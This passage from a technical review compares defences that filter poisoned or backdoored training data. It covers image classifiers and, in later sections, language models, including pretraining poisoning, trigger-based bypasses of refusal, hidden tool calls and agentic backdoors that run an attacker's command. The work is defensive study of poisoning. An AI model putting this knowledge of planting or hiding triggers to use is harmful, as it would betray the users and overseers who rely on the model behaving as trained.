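where $g_j$ is 1 if verified picture $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, $s(x,j)$ is the similarity of the two pictures' features, and $\tau$ sets how much the most similar pictures dominate. SAGE deletes pictures that score at least 0.5. A picture equally similar to all 22 would score only 2/22, or 0.09, so it must resemble the poisoned examples much more than the clean ones. The features come from a network that learned on CIFAR-100 to classify pictures by the same kind of comparison. SAGE fits nothing to the 22 examples, which are far too few to train a detector.

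*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a rival method that deletes isolated pictures during training. The same three researchers also developed Friendly Noise. Every few passes, EPIC selects central pictures in each class, based on how each picture would change the model's weights. It assigns every other picture to the nearest central one, then deletes any central picture that has no others assigned to it. Deep k-NN, another rival, deletes pictures whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours.

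The attacks in the table could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Each ASR is the share of 20 poisoned sets on which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope: poison found / pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR | Gradient Matching: poison found / pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6% | 100% | – | 94.9% | 95% |
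| SAGE | 496 / 832 | 93.8% | 0% | 480 / 897 | 89.9% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 / 363 | 93.9% | 0% | 39 / 225 | 90.1% | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 / 1,000 | 92.4% | 35% | 51 / 1,000 | 89.5% | 40% |
| EPIC | 481 / 9,237 | 94.6% | 15% | 60 / 20,174 | 87.9% | 5% |

The pattern was similar for Feature Collision and at the other two strengths. SAGE always found at least 480 poisoned pictures on average, deleted between about 770 and 1,000 pictures, and kept ASR at or below 5 percent. Meta-Sift never found more than about 105 poisoned pictures. The comparison puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage because it looks for a small clean set, whereas Han and colleagues used the bottom of its ranking to choose 1,000 pictures for deletion. A method that is good at finding the cleanest pictures may not be good at finding the most poisoned ones.

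The accuracy figures for Gradient Matching are also hard to compare with the undefended model's. Deep k-NN deleted only 225 of 50,000 pictures, yet accuracy was almost five points lower than without a defence. So few deletions are unlikely to explain the drop, and the undefended model may have had a different training schedule. Comparing the defended models with each other is safer. EPIC deleted about 19,000 more pictures than SAGE, and its model was two points less accurate.

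#### Why finding little poison can be enough

EPIC removed a much smaller share of Gradient Matching's poison than random deletion would have, yet the attack nearly always failed.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation. They tried combinations of poisoned pictures to find the smallest group that made an attack succeed. When they trained from scratch, only about 8 percent of the Gradient Matching poison mattered, or roughly 40 of 500 pictures. When they trained only the last layer, about 90 percent of the Bullseye Polytope poison mattered. Small changes to a picture can rarely imitate the chosen photograph's effect on a whole network, but can much more easily imitate its effect on one layer. The few pictures that succeed become isolated from the rest of their class during training, while the ineffective ones stay in larger groups, which EPIC keeps. If the 60 poisoned pictures that EPIC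 deleted included most of the 40 or so that mattered, that would explain the low ASR, but Han and colleagues did not check this.

The effective poisoned pictures did not stand out in loss or model confidence. When Yang and colleagues deleted high-loss or low-confidence pictures instead, they lost more clean data and still could not remove the effective poison. A first stage based on loss alone is therefore likely to let some of it through.

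In the EPIC paper's own tests on 100 poisoned sets, Gradient Matching succeeded 45 percent of the time without a defence, and clean accuracy was 95.0 percent. When EPIC selected a tenth of the data as central pictures, the attack succeeded 2.3 percent of the time and accuracy was 92.5 percent. Selecting three tenths lowered attack success by less than two more points, to 0.7 percent, but lowered accuracy by more than five, to 87.1 percent.

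Results for EPIC against Bullseye Polytope on Tiny-ImageNet conflict. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC lowered ASR from 40 percent to zero, but they used only ten poisoned sets. Han and colleagues used 20 and found an ASR of 30 percent both with and without EPIC. SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images on this dataset, and ASR fell to 10 percent, which is four fewer successes in 20 trials.

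### What verified examples cost

SAGE needs far fewer verified pictures than older defences. Several of those assume 100 or 1,000 clean pictures, and one assumes 10,000 on CIFAR-10. But two of SAGE's pictures must be confirmed poison, and those are the hard ones to find.

If 1 percent of the pictures are poisoned, a defender would have to draw about 200 at random to get two poisoned ones, and would also have to recognise them. A defender with the same error rates as the professional inspectors in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues would have to inspect at least 1,400 pictures to catch two poisoned ones with correct labels, and would mark about 130 clean pictures as poisoned.

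Defenders therefore have to get confirmed examples of poison through closer examination. Han and colleagues suggest data forensics and investigating earlier incidents, but they do not estimate how much time or money this would take. A defender with no reason to suspect an attack is unlikely to have such examples.

The choice of clean examples also matters. When the verified set covered every class equally, SAGE needed only two poisoned examples to find most of the poison, and it deleted about 200 clean pictures. With clean examples picked at random, it needed about five poisoned ones to find as much, and it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if someone mistakes a poisoned picture for a clean one. With only two clean examples per class, one such mistake could hide much of the poison.

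### Triggers with many target classes

Many first stages rely on the model learning the trigger sooner than the ordinary task. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo et al., 2024) shows that this holds mainly for attacks with a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the true class, so a triggered picture of class 3 might be labelled as class 4. The model then has to recognise the object before it can give the attacker's answer, which is harder than reacting only to a trigger such as a yellow square. In an untargeted attack, poisoned pictures get random labels, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

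With a single target class, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets and WaNet on CIFAR-10 approached 100 percent within ten training epochs. In the other versions of these attacks, ASR rose more slowly than clean accuracy, and for untargeted attacks it stayed near zero at first. In that case, few poisoned samples have the unusually low early losses that a loss-based filter looks for.

Their method, also called FLARE, looks inside the model instead:

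1. Train a model on the whole poisoned set. For each picture, record the most unusual response in every channel of every layer.
2. Compress these records and leave out the last layers, one at a time, until most of the data holds together as one group. Otherwise, the ordinary classes would form clusters of their own.
3. Divide the pictures into two clusters and delete the more stable one, meaning the one that stays in one piece longer as the required density rises. Pictures with the same trigger should form such a cluster.

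Hou and colleagues compared FLARE with five earlier filters at a poison rate of 10 percent. The table shows the range of results over seven attacks of each type on CIFAR-10.

| Attack type | Poison caught by earlier filters | Poison caught by FLARE | ASR after earlier filters | ASR after FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 0–35% | 96–100% | 42–91% | 0.8–7.3% |
| Untargeted | 0–16% | 81–100% | 73–93% | 0.2–63.6% |

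The 63.6 percent comes from the untargeted version of Blend. Its trigger makes pictures so hard to recognise that a model trained on clean data misclassified 69.6 percent of them, so the figure does not mean that FLARE failed. Detection was weakest on untargeted WaNet, where FLARE missed about 970 of 5,000 poisoned pictures. ASR was still only 1.8 percent, slightly below that of the clean model, so the missed pictures had not created a measurable backdoor.

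When the datasets were not poisoned, FLARE rejected almost none of CIFAR-10 and 2.9 percent of Tiny-ImageNet. It took only three more minutes on CIFAR-10 after the initial training.

### Clean-label backdoors

FLARE did much worse when Han and colleagues tested it on four clean-label backdoors. Each attack poisoned 10 percent of the target class, which is 1 percent of CIFAR-10. Narcissus uses a trigger optimised to resemble the target class, while the three Wicked attacks use ordinary triggers but carefully choose which pictures to poison. The comparison also included Confusion Training, which adds deliberately mislabelled pictures so that a model can fit little except the poison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

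| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.2 / 91.2 | 92.8 / 13.1 | 91.5 / 9.9 | 53.6 / 4.5 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 94.7 / 89.7 | 94.9 / 27.2 | 94.8 / 80.7 | 55.1 / 7.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94.7 / 93.8 | 94.7 / 46.2 | 94.1 / 56.8 | 45.9 / 10.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94.5 / 93.7 | 94.0 / 34.0 | 94.5 / 76.1 | 49.4 / 7.2 |

SAGE keeps nearly all of the accuracy but leaves a backdoor that works between a quarter and half of the time, which is still a serious threat. FLARE has the lowest attack success rate against the Wicked attacks, but the resulting model is useless because it misclassifies about half of all ordinary pictures.

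FLARE's accuracy was probably low because it deleted a large cluster of clean pictures. Its third step chooses one of two clusters, and the wrong choice can discard much of the data. In their own tests, Hou and colleagues found that a slightly higher setting for the second step made FLARE reject 34 percent of the clean pictures under one attack and 41 percent under another. They also did not test poison rates below 2 percent, and poison at 1 percent may be too sparse to form the more stable cluster.

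In its original test against a clean-label attack, FLARE caught all the poison and the ASR was zero. That zero is weak evidence, as it was for HARVEY on Tiny-ImageNet, because at a poison rate of 10 percent on CIFAR-10, the attack must have altered every picture of the target class.

#### Poison in generated pictures

Developers sometimes use an image generator to enlarge a small training set. The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* hides its trigger in the generated pictures and keeps their labels correct. The training sets contained 100 original and about 400 generated pictures per class, and the attacker altered a fifth of the pictures in the target class.

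DataElixir, which regenerates pictures with a diffusion model, weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attack success rate fell from 98.3 to 78.3 percent on a small version of CIFAR-10, from 72.4 to 51.2 percent on ten ImageNet classes, and from 97.6 to 81.5 percent on celebrity faces. One reason is probably that DataElixir only replaces pictures whose labels look doubtful after cleaning, and the poisoned pictures had correct labels. The trigger also came from a diffusion model, so another diffusion model may treat it as a normal part of a picture.

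Human inspection did not help either. Twenty people tried to pick the one altered picture from groups of five and were wrong 80.2 percent of the time, about the same as the 80 percent expected from guessing.

These results come from very small training sets, and the researchers did not report clean accuracy after DataElixir. They also did not test defences that sort samples again or remove labels, so it is unclear whether the attack would survive those.

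### Several attacks at once

Nearly all experiments use one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put seven backdoors with different target classes into CIFAR-10, altering about 8 percent of the pictures in total. The model learned most of the backdoors well, but its clean accuracy was still 91.8 percent, too high to suggest that the data was poisoned.

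| Defence | Average ASR, one attack at a time | Average ASR, seven at once | Clean accuracy, seven at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 90.8% |
| ABL, without unlearning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 90.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 88.4% |

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that would make the model assign pictures to each class, and flags a class if its trigger is unusually small. When most classes have a backdoor, no class stands out, and in this test the method changed nothing. Spectral Signatures, which deletes the 15 percent of pictures with the most unusual features, stopped some attacks completely but left three with an attack success rate (ASR) above 90 percent.

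ABL did better against seven attacks combined than against one, but it had been weak to begin with. Alex and colleagues found its unlearning step unstable, so they instead deleted the 15 percent of pictures with the lowest loss and retrained. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the original method works.

One attack can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, a one-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1 percent on its own but 93 percent alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that a larger trigger in the same corner made the model more sensitive to that part of the image.

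Their defence, BaDLoss, avoids having to decide whether poison has high or low losses. It records each picture's loss over 30 passes and compares this list with those of 250 pictures known to be clean. If $\mathbf{s}(x)$ is the list for picture $x$ and $N(x)$ contains the 50 clean pictures with the most similar lists, the suspicion score is

$$b(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j \in N(x)} \lVert \mathbf{s}(x) - \mathbf{s}(j) \rVert.$$

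A picture scores high if the model learns it unusually fast or unusually slowly. Both directions matter because the speed depends on the poison rate as well as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the model learned a blended noise pattern more slowly than clean pictures when the poison was rare and more quickly when it was common.

BaDLoss deletes the 40 percent of pictures with the highest scores. With 8 percent of the pictures poisoned, it deletes at least a third of the clean ones, even if the ranking is perfect. The effect on accuracy is easier to see with a single attack, where clean accuracy averaged 85.1 percent, compared with 91.9 percent without a defence. A second stage would have a lot of clean data to recover, but Alex and colleagues did not test any method that recovers it.

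Against BaDLoss, the clean-label attack still succeeded 33.5 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks. On GTSRB with six attacks, the average success rate was 10.3 percent, but one attack reached 49.3 percent. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may also delete too many images from small classes, whose losses fluctuate more.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these defences have not been tested against poison designed to evade them. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker trying to evade EPIC would have to cluster the effective poisoned images so that EPIC no longer identifies them as isolated. They expect this to take substantial resources and weaken the attack, but they did not test it. Koh and colleagues had already shown that clustered poison can be effective against linear models while requiring few resources, though this may not hold for deep networks.

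Han and colleagues point out that an attacker would normally know neither SAGE's feature network nor the 22 verified pictures, which makes it hard to move poison towards the clean examples. But the attacker could still make the poisoned pictures less alike, and then two examples might no longer represent the rest. They left this for future work. Alex and colleagues also concede that an attacker could tune the poison until its losses follow those of clean pictures, but they did not test how effective the attack would still be.

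Hou and colleagues tested FLARE, as Gao and colleagues had tested ASD. They used Ada-Patch, an existing attack designed to make poisoned and clean pictures look similar inside the model. FLARE caught 92.1 percent of the poison and rejected 1.05 percent of the clean pictures. But Ada-Patch is older than FLARE, so its designers could not have aimed it at FLARE's way of combining layers. Hou and colleagues also do not report the ASR after retraining. At the 10 percent poison rate they used, FLARE would have left about 395 poisoned pictures in the training set. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 250 were enough for four of the six attacks.

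## How leftover poison turns into attack success

ASR does not fall in proportion to the poison removed. It often stays high until few poisoned samples remain and then drops steeply.

### Where the drop comes

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports that, without a defence, BadNets succeeded on CIFAR-10 98.4 percent of the time with 500 poisoned pictures, 96.7 percent with 250, 93.6 percent with 100 and 91.8 percent with 50. Cutting the poison by nine tenths therefore lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points. The attacker poisoned the pictures nearest the boundary between classes first, so 50 pictures that happen to survive a filter might work less well.

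*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found the drop at even lower numbers, with attacks failing when cleaning left only tens of poisoned pictures or fewer. The drop can also be very steep. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adapt an existing language model to a new task. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack had a measurable effect with 15 poisoned samples. It succeeded about half the time with 19 and more than 90 percent of the time with 23, so removing four of the 23 would roughly halve ASR.

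If an attack needs at least $k$ poisoned samples and the attacker plants $P$, the filter must catch a share

$$t > 1 - \frac{k}{P}.$$

Getting down to $k = 50$ poisoned samples means removing 90 percent of 500 but 99 percent of 5,000. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more samples, although a larger group may be easier to find. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining without 80 percent of the manipulated samples did not remove their effects, even though the attacker had manipulated only 1 percent of the training set. In a training set of 50,000, 100 manipulated samples would remain.

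The number of poisoned samples an attack needs also varies. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) describes a filter that caught around 90 percent of the poison in most settings. After retraining, the attack success rate was below 0.52 percent for most attacks, but it could remain high for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and for Blend on two larger image datasets.

### The number of poisoned samples and their share

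Measuring poison as a rate assumes that clean data dilutes it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text.

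The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger. Three runs for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents produced 72 models.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

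The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For $\beta$ poisoned samples in a set of $n$, the following equation fitted the results closely:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

The table shows ASR values calculated from this equation.

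| Poisoned samples | 1,000 samples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |

Removing 40 of 80 poisoned samples hardly changes the attack success rate (ASR), but removing another 20 lowers it by 23 to 35 points. With 20 poisoned samples, making the training set a hundred times larger lowers ASR by only 12 points, while removing ten of the poisoned samples lowers it by more than 40. The number of poisoned samples needed for a given ASR grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. For an ASR of 80 percent, it rises from about 30 in a set of 1,000 to 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

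A likely reason is that clean samples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link between trigger and answer. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn this link. If so, adding clean samples should help a defender who fixes the total number of training steps, because the model trains on each poisoned sample less often. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the model trains on each poisoned sample equally often, regardless of the size of the set.

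Other training choices affect how much poison an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an ASR above 80 percent required 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean data eventually brought ASR close to zero. A defender might therefore train on the doubtful samples first and the reliable ones last, but this experiment did not include a cleaning method.

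*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that 300 poisoned samples worked equally well against image-text models among 50,000 samples and among three million. With only 75, the attack remained strong up to a million samples but weakened at two and three million. Diluting the poison with more clean data can therefore help when the number of poisoned samples is already close to the minimum the attack needs.

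*SilentCall* (2026) tested hidden tool calls, in which a language model secretly uses a program when it sees a trigger. Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached 90 percent ASR with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, and success became common at about 1,000. Even when they made up 49 percent of the training set, 750 poisoned samples did not reliably succeed. Clean data also helped hide the attack. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor fired on more than 10 percent of prompts without the trigger.

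The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. Their backdoor also had to survive three later stages of clean training. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, about 500,000 poisoned documents made a 4-billion-parameter model run the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0 percent of test prompts. The rate was 0.8 percent with about 50,000 documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. Each rate comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the last two is probably noise.

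### What a lower poison rate is worth

A second stage can lower the poison rate without making the model safer if attack success depends mostly on the number of poisoned samples, as it may have in Mendata's tests with reference sets of different sizes. In the earlier calculation with 56 poisoned pictures, the second stage lowered the rate but added poisoned pictures, which would make such an attack slightly stronger.

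In the hypothetical set of 50,000 samples, the second stage raised leftover poison from 5 samples to 25. That increase does almost no harm if the attack needs 50 poisoned samples, but it creates a working backdoor if the attack needs only 20. Extra clean data is still useful for accuracy, but a defender should not count it as protection unless tests on the same kind of model show that dilution weakens the attack.

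The number of leftover poisoned samples is not enough to predict attack success, because some samples influence a model more than others. A few poisoned samples in the trusted set could undermine ASD and I-BAU, for example, because both methods use that set repeatedly.

### Removing poison and removing clean data

A filter removes both poison and clean data, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two removals. To test each effect separately for TraceGuard, Li and colleagues used the true poison labels to build different versions of the same training set. Shadowcast, MP-Nav and TokenSwap attack the fine-tuning of models that write text about pictures, while ToxicTextCLIP attacks models that match pictures with text. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), in percent, from one training run.

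| Samples removed | Shadowcast | MP-Nav | ToxicTextCLIP | TokenSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 / 97.2 | 88.3 / 94.3 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 55.0 / 76.8 |
| All poison, no clean data | 69.5 / 0.2 | 70.2 / 0.2 | 84.7 / 1.6 | 98.9 / 1.1 |
| Only the poison TraceGuard caught | 69.7 / 0.2 | 69.7 / 0.2 | 85.0 / 79.0 | 93.9 / 6.5 |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 72.0 / 0.2 | 74.5 / 0.8 | 81.6 / 91.7 | 93.9 / 6.3 |
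| Random clean samples, same number | 93.0 / 98.2 | 82.3 / 76.0 | 84.7 / 94.4 | 28.2 / 73.8 |

For Shadowcast and MP-Nav, removing only poison lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. These attacks use plausible pairs of pictures and text, which may also have helped the model learn its normal task. A drop in accuracy after cleaning therefore doesn't prove that the filter deleted too much clean data. For TokenSwap, but not for these two attacks, removing all the poison raised clean accuracy, by 44 points.

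ToxicTextCLIP shows that an attack can still succeed when little of the poison remains. TraceGuard missed 8.7 percent of the poison, which was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.0 percent. Removing that remainder lowered the ASR to 1.6 percent.

ASR was higher still, at 91.7 percent, when the model also lost the clean samples that TraceGuard had flagged. Losing clean data may strengthen the attack, but the increase could also be chance. In another test, the same attack had an ASR of 93.1 percent without any filtering, compared with 81.2 percent in this one. TokenSwap's ASR after TraceGuard varied even more, at 39.2 percent in the main comparison and 6.3 percent in this test.

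A separate test with three runs per result shows that deleting more data is not enough by itself. Against three other attacks, TraceGuard lowered average ASR to 1.6, 0.1 and 4.2 percent. Removing the same number of samples at random left ASR at 28.4, 57.5 and 88.8 percent, compared with 34.4, 67.2 and 88.7 percent when nothing was removed.

### Random and perfect removal in image classifiers

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran a similar comparison on image classifiers. (This is a different group from the one behind EPIC and SafeCLIP.) Their filter, SCR, uses 30 verified clean pictures per class, which adds up to 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. It approximates the features $h$ of each training picture with a weighted average of the features $h_j$ of clean pictures from the same class. The part that the average cannot explain is

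$$r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

An unusual picture can have a large remainder without being poisoned, so SCR looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share. If this shared shift is much stronger in one class than in the others, SCR deletes the pictures in that class that lie far along it. On average, SCR caught more than 99.5 percent of the poison on each of three datasets and deleted less than 2 percent of the clean pictures. It deleted nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the datasets.

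They then trained new models on the cleaned data. Random removal deleted the same number of pictures from each class as SCR did, while perfect removal deleted all the poison and nothing else. The results are averages over the attacks.

| Dataset and removal | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SCR | 94.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
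| CIFAR-10, perfect | 94.9% | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 74.3% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SCR | 74.8% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, perfect | 74.6% | 89.9% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, random | 62.9% | 67.6% | 59.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SCR | 63.1% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, perfect | 63.0% | 88.2% | 1.1% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than half a point within each dataset, while ASR ranged from about 1 percent or less to as much as 94 percent. SCR's slightly lower ASR than perfect removal is not evidence of better protection, because SCR also deleted clean pictures, probably mostly from the target class, so the new model was less likely to predict that class by accident. On CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly deleted roughly 950 clean pictures, almost a fifth of the target class if they all came from it.

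### When filtering barely changes the result

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write hardware designs from text instructions. Poisoned training samples link certain words in the instruction to a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. The method combines deletion with repair. It first converts each design into a graph of how data flows through it and rejects designs that a neural network flags as suspicious. It then rewrites each remaining instruction in several ways and keeps the version with the lowest estimated risk.

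The researchers fine-tuned two models on sets of about 1,000 samples and tested them on 125 instructions with triggers, covering five kinds of hardware. After training, they also tried rewording users' instructions to disturb any trigger before it reached the model.

| Defence | ASR, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | ASR, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filtered training data | 91% | 94% |
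| Reworded user instructions | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

If the test instructions were spread evenly over the five kinds of hardware, the detailed results imply that filtering prevented five of 118 successful attacks on Qwen and one of 119 on CodeLlama. The difference for CodeLlama could easily be due to chance. On a standard test of hardware code, Qwen solved 37.1 percent of problems on the first try both with and without filtering, and CodeLlama's score changed by less than a point.

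Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how much poison their filter caught. In the LoRA experiment, 23 poisoned samples among about 550 were enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent. SafeTune also trained LoRA adapters, so a filter that missed a few dozen samples could have left the backdoor almost intact.

### Tuning without seeing the attack success rate

A defender must decide how many doubtful samples to readmit, but can measure only clean accuracy. Readmitting more samples usually raises clean accuracy, and a successful backdoor barely lowers it. In the LoRA study, clean accuracy stayed almost constant as the attack went from harmless to reliable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. A defender who chooses the setting with the best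 clean accuracy will therefore tend to readmit too many samples.

The MP-Nav attack is an extreme example. Li and colleagues trained models on nine versions of the data, using different filters or none. The two versions with an attack success rate (ASR) below 1 percent had the lowest clean accuracy, 71.2 and 74.2 percent. The other seven had clean accuracy between 85.2 and 89.0 percent and ASR between 74.3 and 96.3 percent. A defender who chose the version with the highest clean accuracy would also have chosen the one with the highest ASR.

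Setting a limit on accuracy loss does not solve the problem. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested repairs of backdoored models and found that, for some of them, ASR fell roughly linearly as the defender accepted a greater loss of clean accuracy. Without the trigger, a defender can't tell whether losing another point of accuracy would remove the backdoor or achieve nothing.

Researchers can measure attack success rate (ASR) while they develop a method, so even its default settings may reflect information that a defender lacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends tuning competing methods with equal effort. Equal tuning makes comparisons fairer, but users still have to choose settings for attacks they haven't seen.

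#### Planting a known trigger

Researchers have applied the idea of measuring ASR with a planted backdoor to related problems. *Pick your Poison* (2023) used a planted BadNets backdoor to choose settings for five methods that repair trained models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) fine-tuned several clean and several poisoned copies of a language model, then chose the detector settings that caught the most planted backdoors while keeping false alarms below 10 percent. Neither paper used planted triggers to decide how many training samples to readmit.

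The planted attack may also be easier to stop than the real one. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that Fine-Pruning, a defence that removes suspicious neurons, worked against a BadNets backdoor but failed against the same backdoor after training with different settings. A defender should therefore try several kinds of trigger, including clean-label ones. The number of planted samples also matters, because the test can't help the defender choose a setting if the attack fails at all of them, as it might with 20 samples, or succeeds at all of them, as it might with 5,000.

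#### Checking accuracy class by class

Per-class accuracy can reveal damage that the average hides, as it did for speed-limit signs in the original BadNets experiment. Results from Yang and colleagues provide a partial test of this check, although they did not use it for tuning. On CIFAR-100, random removal lowered target-class accuracy by about 12 points compared with training on the original clean data.

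Most of that loss probably came from deleting clean pictures of the target class, so the check is better at detecting excessive filtering than leftover poison. On CIFAR-10, random removal and SCR differed by 0.4 points in target-class accuracy but by 93 points in attack success rate. Small classes also give noisy results. With 50 test pictures and an accuracy of 82 percent, the standard error is more than five points.

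#### Capping how much returns

More direct evidence supports a cap on readmission. Capping T-Core's pool at 90 percent of the data would have prevented the jump in Blend's attack success rate, but Zhang and colleagues could tell where to stop only because they knew the trigger.

A fixed cap also fails if the defender underestimates the amount of poison. When Li and colleagues always removed 5 percent of the data, ASR stayed between 59 and 100 percent across five attacks, while TraceGuard's variable cap kept it at or below 3.2 percent. In one test where 20 percent of the data was poisoned, a 5 percent cap would have been too low even with a perfect ranking, and ASR was 97.6 percent. But a variable cap can remove far too much. With 25 percent poison from TokenSwap, TraceGuard caught every poisoned sample but deleted half of the data, including a third of the clean samples.
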